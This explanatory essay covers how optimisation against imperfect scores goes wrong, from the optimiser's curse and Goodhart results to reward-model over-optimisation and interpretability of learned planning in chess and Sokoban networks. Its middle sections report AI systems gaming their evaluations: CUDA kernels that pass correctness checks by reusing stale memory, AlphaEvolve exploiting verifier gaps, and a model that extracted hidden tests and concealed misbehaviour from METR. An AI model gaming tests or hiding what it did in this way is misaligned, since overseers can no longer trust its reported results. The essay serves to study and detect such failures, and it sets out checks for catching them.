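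Making the test more accurate can help more than testing more candidates. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, worth accounts on average for only a tenth of the winner's score. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 then raises the winner's expected worth from 0.8 to 1.0. Reducing the standard deviation of the errors back to 1, with 1,000 candidates, would raise it to 2.3.

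The disappointment is smaller when the candidates differ a lot in worth, because errors then rarely decide the winner. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, with errors of standard deviation 1. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. According to their 2007 correction, it falls to 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 if they are three units apart, in which case the best option wins 98% of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for a gap of one unit because of a mistake in the simulation.

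Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. In the example with equal errors, halving every score removes the disappointment and leaves the ranking unchanged. When some scores are less reliable than others, the adjustment can change the winner. A candidate that scores 3 on a test with an error of 2 has an expected worth of 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6, while one that scores 2 on a test with an error of 1 has an expected worth of 1.0.

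The adjustment requires knowing how widely true worth varies. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates this from all the scores. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, published a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, used the same kind of analysis. One of its authors writes in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the paper has been cited only three times in 20 years.

### When a few errors are enormous

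Normally distributed errors exceed 6 standard deviations only about once in a billion draws. Bugs, loopholes and misread instruments can produce errors of any size. A *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, describes these errors better.

One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Half of its errors are within 0.76 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the normal distribution, so in everyday use the two are hard to tell apart. But an error above 6 turns up about once in 215 draws. If worth stays normal and the errors follow this distribution, a high score means something quite different:

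| Score | Expected worth, normal errors | Expected worth, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The reason is that the distribution of errors affects which way of reaching a high score is more likely. With normal errors, a score of 6 made up of 3 points of worth and 3 of error is about 8,000 times as likely as one made up entirely of error. With the heavy-tailed errors, a score made up entirely of error is more than eight times as likely as the even split, because a single huge error is more likely than a moderately large error combined with exceptional worth.

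More searching now lowers the winner's expected worth. The top-scoring candidate has an expected worth of about 0.8 when chosen from ten, about 0.7 from 100 and about 0.35 from 1,000. The winning score still rises with more candidates, and is typically around 12 for 1,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They study how the average worth of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of worth and heavy-tailed, and worth has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to that of an unselected candidate. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the errors are independent of worth but have tails as thin as the normal distribution's, and worth has no upper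 limit, the average grows without limit. They also show that with heavy-tailed errors, a small KL divergence from the baseline does not rule out catastrophic Goodhart.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would. In one test they scored 16,000 short texts written by a language model, and in others they scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distributions mostly looked normal, though one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found only modest scores. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the tests covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. They also measured the scores rather than the errors in them, because nobody could observe the errors separately.

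Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the weaker assumption. A footnote gives a case where errors average zero at every level of worth and have thin tails, but selection still fails. Worth is standard normal, and the score is exact except for mediocre candidates, those with a worth between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly all belong to mediocre candidates with lucky errors. The footnote says the average worth of these candidates approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. The correct limit is 1, because the mediocre candidates closest to 1 need the smallest errors to score that high. The example still shows selection failing, since stricter selection cannot push the average worth above 1.

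### A score that leaves something out

In these examples, a perfect measurement would solve the problem, but it would not help when the score accurately measures the wrong thing. The program that designed a lens 20 metres thick calculated the lens's optical properties correctly, so testing the lens again would have given the same excellent score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this kind of failure. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and people's utility rises with each of them. The attributes draw on limited resources, so past some point raising one means lowering another. The score depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The optimiser eventually pushes the score as high as it can go.

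Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes that people care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No attribute can go below zero, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The score counts only the first two attributes, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. As the optimiser raises the first two attributes, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which has the highest possible utility, 20. It then continues to about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the score has risen from 6 to about 14.1 and utility has fallen from 18 to about 14.1.

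Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the score, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the score includes. The score would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

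The second theorem is that optimising an incomplete score eventually takes utility below any chosen level, provided that some attribute missing from the score can fall far enough. The theorem requires *compactness*, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any level of utility chosen in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the guarantee fails without compactness.

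The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak to show that optimisation does harm. Suppose people's utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. This example satisfies compactness. If the score counts only happiness, the optimiser ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where utility is 4.25. That is a loss if it started at x = y = 3, where utility was 6, but a gain if it started at x = y = 2, where utility was 4. The lower limit on beauty prevents the disaster that the theorem seems to predict.

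Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. An S-shaped rescaling can squeeze all utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser still reaches the same state, and people like that state no better than before.

He suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every state with the highest possible utility, some attribute missing from the score is above its minimum. The first theorem then implies that optimising the score never reaches the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, optimising the score eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

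The recommender meets the second condition when it starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6. Without any community well-being, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, which is below the starting total of 18. But the condition is stricter than it needs to be. If the system starts at 5, 5, 3 and 3, utility is 16 and the condition fails, yet utility still falls to 14.1 because the optimiser sacrifices both missing attributes, while the condition considers only one at a time. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it already follows from the first theorem that the attribute will reach its minimum. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first theorem and on the assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources.

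The results still support a conditional warning that an attribute which matters, competes for resources and is missing from the score will end at its minimum if the optimisation goes far enough. Whether people end up worse off than they began depends on where they started and how low the attribute can go, and losses can be unlimited only if the attribute has no effective floor. As Neth stresses, none of these results show when this will happen. A search that stops early, as most do, may stop while utility is still rising.

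A score can also fail badly by slightly overvaluing something that is only a means to an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal and then spends a very long time back in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 100 points and the wait averages 10,000 steps, so that repeatedly reaching the goal earns about 0.01 points a step. If the score's only error is to add 5 points, a twentieth of the main reward, for each step spent at a useful halfway point, the agent earns about 500 times as much by staying there forever.

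### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a score diverges from the intended aim in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and recorded how the gold model scored them.

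The small model's score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. They plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n selection, the gold score was close to

d × (α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each small model. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, the last term had the logarithm of d in place of d. Larger small models, and ones trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

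With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats). Best-of-n selection reaches this peak with about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of a million answers would take about 700 times as much work and lower the gold score to 1.02.

These curves come from 2022 models, and the gold model was itself a stand-in for people, so the positions of the peaks do not carry over to current systems. It is also unsettled why worth falls after the peak. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have thin-tailed errors, which would not make worth fall if the errors were independent of it. They favour the explanation that the errors depend on worth, so that answers which exploit a flaw in the reward model tend to be bad in other ways too. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

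More recent work often replaces the gold model with tasks withheld from the optimiser. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses such tasks to test agents that repeatedly rewrite programs to make them faster or better. It covers thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent set-ups, and treats improvement on a quick test without improvement on the real tasks as a central way for such agents to fail. In work like this, people write the program that computes the score, and exploiting a single gap in that program can raise the score more than any real improvement would.

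### Programs that beat their tests

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolutionary search with language models. Its candidates were CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator checked that each kernel gave the right answer and timed it against the ordinary version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Sakana reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median factor of 1.52, and had made some operations at least 50 times as fast. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that the publicity promised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

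Outsiders tried the kernels within days and could not confirm the claims. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the check on its answers. In a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana accepted this and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper.

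The largest speed-ups deserved the most suspicion, because heavy-tailed errors dominate the top of a ranking. A kernel that does no work finishes almost instantly, so its apparent speed-up can be enormous. The median is less sensitive to a few such cases, but the statement did not include a count of affected kernels, so we can't tell from it how much of the median speed-up of 1.52 was real.

A kernel that does nothing can pass a correctness test. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a Stanford revision of a benchmark for such programs, lists this trick among common exploits. The evaluator first runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in a block of memory. When the kernel then allocates memory for its own result, it may receive the same block with the old answer still in it. If the kernel returns the block unchanged, the evaluator compares the right answer with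 itself. The list also includes programs that call existing library functions instead of new kernels, and programs that contain a new kernel but never use it.

Reinforcement learning has run into the same problem as Sakana's evolutionary search. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained this way to write CUDA kernels, and calls such exploits prevalent. The model could trick the evaluator or copy the reference program, so its developers added strict rules that rejected the tricks they had found.

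A search can exploit flaws in the set-up even in mathematics, where tests can be exact. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited such flaws instead of solving the problem, but they do not say how often this happened.

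Some loopholes arose because the verifier checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all 101 points, but it falls to −1 halfway between each neighbouring pair. If functions with large negative stretches score better, a search could easily find one like this. Checking the function at random points chosen after the search would expose the problem immediately.

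Georgiev and colleagues found another kind of loophole when the set-up relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. In other cases the verifier worked correctly, but the search drifted towards trivial solutions, and they had to redesign the score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study with AlphaEvolve, accordingly includes designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics among the mathematician's jobs, along with proving that a pattern found by the search holds in general.

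In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, could not determine how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model cheated on a set of software tasks. METR usually uses these tasks to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

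METR counts it as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how to score such attempts:

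| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both use the same model and the same runs. Counting the cheating attempts as successes mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding them can also bias the estimate, because they were spread unevenly across tasks, and without them METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

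METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced a narrower range.

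### Five checks on a winner

These failures have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss another. The easiest check is to compare the score with a known limit, which requires no new test. The delivery firm that knows its best route must be at least 50 km long can reject a claimed route of 45 km. Simple arithmetic can give a limit for kernels too. If a calculation has to move 4 gigabytes of data on a chip that can move 2,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. If the ordinary version takes 5 milliseconds, no kernel that does the whole calculation can be more than 2.5 times as fast. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's revised benchmark includes a guideline for this kind of check. In mathematics, if a score beats a proven bound, there is a mistake in the verifier, the score or the proof.

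A score within the known limits can still be false, so the next check is to rescore the winner with an independent test. Ideally, someone else writes the test without reusing the evaluator's code, and the search never has access to it. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar with sets of points that AlphaEvolve had found for a geometry problem. They asked another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of the sets, and compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases. For one result, they also had a third system, AlphaProof, turn the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line.

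An independent test is also the best chance of noticing something the score leaves out, but only if it measures more than the original test did. A second panel of tasters would not discover that loaf F goes stale overnight, because somebody would have to keep a loaf for two days to find out.

Retesting the winner on fresh data shows how much of its score was luck. In the example with normal errors, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 on average and would average 2.3 on a second test with new errors. A fall of that size is ordinary regression to the mean, not a sign of cheating. A winner that cheats can also keep its whole score on fresh data, because a kernel that returns somebody else's answer from memory may do so for every new input. The retest can't also be used to choose the winner. If the baker retests the ten best loaves and keeps whichever does best the second time, that loaf's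 second score is inflated too, and an unbiased estimate requires a third test.

After that, someone should read the winner, or a record of what it did. This reveals a kernel that is never called, or a solution that looks up the expected answer, even when every number looks plausible. It works less well when the winner is long or hard to understand, or when the system hides what it has done. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but found it somewhat reassuring that most of the undesirable behaviour was fairly obvious. It warned that a future model that seems to misbehave much less may have learned to avoid detection.

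The last check is to look through the search's log for sudden jumps in the best score. With normal errors, the best score rises slowly. After 1,000 candidates it is usually between 4 and 5, and the chance that the next 1,000 include a score above 10 is less than one in a billion. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, that chance is about two in three. If the candidates are independent draws, a jump of that size is therefore strong evidence against normal errors. But most searches build on earlier candidates, so a real improvement can also cause a jump, as when the last digit of a combination opens the lock. The log doesn't show which of these happened, but it does identify the first candidate to make the jump. Comparing that candidate with its parent usually takes much less reading than examining the final winner.

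## Inspecting what a search has produced

Inspecting a search's winning design is a useful check only if someone can understand the design. In a well-known example, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to produce an electronic circuit that worked although nobody could say how. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task, which was to tell apart two square-wave tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other.

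The task would be easy with a clock or a few external components for timing the input, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip with 64 × 64 cells. A computer can set each cell to act as one of various logic gates and choose how it connects to its neighbours. Each cell responds in less than 5 billionths of a second, while the faster tone repeats every ten-thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to distinguish durations at least 20,000 times as long as the delay in any one cell.

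Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. The search kept a population of 50, loaded each candidate onto the real chip, and played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took more than two weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

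An earlier version of the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and it failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson also had to adjust the new score to give zero to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, because otherwise the search got stuck on them.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The chip's makers designed each cell to switch cleanly between on and off, but the search could use any other behaviour of the transistors. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

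### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. He also wrote a program that set the cells' outputs to a constant value one at a time, and kept each one constant if the circuit still worked as well as before. When it finished, 32 of the 100 cells were still needed.

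Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding one such cell's output constant badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used that output. These cells must have affected their neighbours by some route other than the normal wires. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on the conditions of the search. It worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures the chip had been in during the search, but became unreliable when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he loaded the circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, unsurprisingly, since the search had scored circuits only in the original region. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance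 there.

A later article, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, explains much more about the circuit. The output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and it settles within 200 billionths of a second. The circuit responds to how long the input was high (500 millionths of a second for the low tone and 50 millionths for the high one). But about 20 billionths of a second after the input goes high, the logic gates lock into a fixed state, and the analysts could find no activity in the circuit until the input fell again. Even the circuit's power consumption dropped to its resting level.

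Something other than the normal action of the gates must therefore store the duration. The analysts ruled out several explanations, including stray pulses circulating in the loops and heat from the chip. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips ever worked. The analysts' best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge while the input is high, but they could not confirm it.

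When the input falls, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the input was high. The other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside the wires that carry signals between these parts, and they appear to adjust the delays along those wires.

An engineer might worry that such a strange circuit would suddenly fail after months of normal operation, and no five-second test could rule that out. Even this incomplete explanation showed that such a failure was very unlikely, because the circuit returns to the same logical state every time the input goes high.

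### Search compared with design

A human engineer would not have designed Thompson's circuit, because nobody can keep track of every electrical interaction on a chip. As Thompson explains, engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at larger scales. This excludes some efficient circuits, but people can understand the ones that remain.

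Flint bases a general argument on this contrast in *Search versus design* (2020). He says design alternates between two activities. In *construction*, a designer puts materials together until something works. In *factorisation*, the designer reorganises the result into parts, each with a simple and accurate description of what it does. For example, a programmer using a database needs to know that one command stores a row in a table and another retrieves it, but not which bits change in the computer's memory. Flint calls a part together with its description an *abstraction layer*. A car is made of such parts, which are made of smaller ones, and each level adds only a limited amount of detail to learn.

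Flint sees search as construction without factorisation. It keeps whatever passes the test, whether or not people can understand it. Most of the programs or networks that would pass are tangled, so a search normally returns a tangled one.

His main example is a program for sorting whole numbers, where one mistake would kill many people. Even if a neural network sorts every test list correctly, the tests don't establish what it will do with longer lists or larger numbers than those tested. A short program can be easier to trust. For example, one might repeatedly swap neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order until no such pair remains. Each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by one, so the program must eventually stop. When it does, no number is larger than the next, so the whole list is in order, however long it is.

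Flint concludes that people have automated search but not design. More computing power therefore produces more things that work, without giving people more reason to trust them. He proposes research into automating design, though he admits nobody really knows what design is.

Readers of the post objected that designers also search, through trial and error, and may search through possibilities in their heads without noticing. Flint agreed about trial and error, but said that when his code fails a test, he usually learns about a general kind of mistake and corrects his understanding as well as the code. He had also kept notes on about five hours of his own programming, which felt more like following familiar recipes than searching. This is weak evidence, since he was writing one simple script, and he accepted that much of his thinking might have been unconscious.

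Another objection is that a search could look for a product and an explanation together, scoring them as a pair. Flint replied that the search would need some way to test whether the explanation was true of the product, and he did not see where that would come from. If people simply rated the explanations, the search might select persuasive ones instead of accurate ones. He discussed an attempt by Mike Wu and colleagues to train medical networks whose answers a simple decision tree could predict. The tree agreed with the network on about 85–90% of test cases. But training had made only the network's answers resemble the tree's, not its internal workings, so the tree did not help explain the cases where they disagreed.

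A search can also produce things with recognisable parts, as evolution has done with organs and cells. Flint accepts this, but points out that biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them. To understand something, people need an explanation of each part as well as a way to divide it into parts. For the same reason, a designed product can baffle someone who has no documentation. When one reader imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, Flint replied that Newton could learn how they work if he also got the explanations that engineers have today.

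The machine learning researcher Cynthia Rudin suggests avoiding the problem by searching for a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if–then rules. Many models usually score almost equally well on the same training data, so one of them may be this simple. Flint thinks this is promising but too restrictive, because people can also understand complicated machines that come with a good manual.

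His claim about automation is weaker now than it was in 2020. Language models can write programs divided into named functions, with comments that explain each one, which is at least part of what he meant by design. But the comments can be wrong, so someone still has to check them against the code. The language models were also produced by a search, and they came without documentation of how they work internally.

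### Reading the numbers inside a network

A trained network is easier to study than Thompson's chip in one respect. Connecting a measuring wire to the chip sometimes changed how the circuit behaved, or stopped it working. A researcher can read any number inside a network without disturbing the rest, change that number, and run the same calculation again, but it is difficult to find out what the numbers mean.

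Early work by Chris Olah and colleagues identified small groups of connected units in networks that classify photographs. In one group, detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues combined into a detector for dogs' heads. Flint was impressed by this work but pointed out that explaining a whole network this way was still far off.

Researchers often combine two techniques, probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small model that tries to predict some fact, such as the next move in a game, from the numbers inside the network. If it succeeds, those numbers contain information about the fact, but the network may not be using it. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes some of the numbers and checks whether the output changes, which can show that the network uses them. Interventions are most informative when the researcher has predicted the change beforehand.

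These techniques have helped to answer the question of whether a trained network can carry out a search that nobody wrote into it. The photograph-labeller does not, because it evaluates a fixed function and tries no alternatives, but another trained network might.

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training on varied tasks could produce a learned search, because a compact general method can outperform a store of separate answers. Suppose a courier firm with 1,000 customers wants a network that plans rounds of 20 stops. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the 20 customers, so no network could store a route for each. A short routine that compares possible routes can work for all of them. Training that favours compact methods may produce such a routine.

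The possibility matters because a network that searches must have an objective, and that objective could differ from the training score yet lead to the same behaviour on every training example.

The main counterargument is that training doesn't reward compactness. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmer time, but a short program can be very slow to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. With ten different numbers, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while the neighbour-swapping program needs at most 45 swaps.

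A typical network performs a fixed number of steps, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to work well within that limit. A search routine's short description gives it little or no advantage in training. Each alternative it evaluates also uses computation that the network could have used for better rules of thumb. If this argument is right, training is more likely to produce a large collection of such rules than a search routine.

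The argument is compatible with a network that uses rules of thumb to pick out a few promising possibilities and then compares only those. Whether that counts as search depends on how many alternatives someone thinks a search must consider. People who debated the argument disagreed about the network that suggests moves in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. One participant thought it was probably the clearest case of learned search in any current system. The argument's proponent was unsure, but expected that it did not search at all because it learns by imitating the results of an external search.

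### Look-ahead in a chess network

Experiments on a similar network have since provided some evidence. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the external search. The network takes in a position and, after a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for each legal move. Even on its own, it is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

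The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line. They removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for the easier ones. About 22,500 were left. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

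This can be tested because each layer holds a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece, in which it preferred a different move. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gives the winning move a much lower probability, it was relying on information stored at that square.

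They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. That would lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

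Networks like Leela pass information between squares through *attention heads*, components that give a weight to each pair of squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random parameters.

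These results show that Leela does more than apply rules of thumb to the current position, but they concern a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network searches, by which they mean comparing several lines. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, and the experiments do not show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

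### Correct moves that the network discarded

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied what happens to the results of this look-ahead. They removed the contribution of every layer after a chosen one to see which move the network would make at that point. The network's playing strength rises from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,670 just before the last one, and to 2,268 with all the layers.

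In many puzzles, the winning move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Selection criteria much the same as those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles of this kind. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move mattered in the same way as in the solved puzzles, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers apply a preference for safe play, which is useful in most games but wrong in these positions.

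They checked whether training had rewarded the wrong move. The network learns to imitate the results of an external search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its weight to the winning move. The network played safe even though the training score would have penalised it for doing so if these positions had come up in training.

Researchers tested the explanation by adjusting the numbers in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% in a general collection of 10,000, and it recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. The recovery is limited evidence for the explanation, because the answers to these puzzles are so often sacrifices that any push towards aggressive play might help. In the general collection, the adjustment also solved 34.4%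 of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, where there was no discarded answer to restore.

Whatever caused the override, finding a correct algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict its output, since another part may discard the algorithm's result. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network never found the right one. Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one network, but they cite studies of language models with similar findings. In those studies, the right answer was readable in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it because of misleading examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

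### Plans in a box-pushing game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a full search. The paper studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The network's designers gave it no model of the rules and no planning routine. It learned by playing 250 million moves, and it performs three rounds of computation before each move.

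The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and if so in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own steps in the same way. Each probe took only the 32 numbers for its square as input and had five possible outputs (up, down, left, right and never), so it had just 160 adjustable weights. With so few weights, a probe was unlikely to be computing the solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

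Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the network extended some routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one example, it started with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues also gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation by making the player stand still for its first five moves. Over these rounds the plans improved, matching the player's later moves more closely. The researchers then compared versions of the network saved at different stages of training. Versions with more readable plans generally solved more additional levels when given this extra time.

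To test whether the network used its plans, the researchers tried to change the plans. Each probe provides a pattern of 32 numbers that stands for an answer such as "never" or "left". They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, then added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the longer one. The intervention succeeded if the player finished the level by the longer route, which it would normally avoid. They used 200 levels to test the player's route and another 200 to test a box's route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random patterns of similar size.

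| Intervention | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 2 | Success in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between repeats, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. But the probe patterns did much better on average in every layer, and they changed the player's behaviour in the way Bush and colleagues had predicted.

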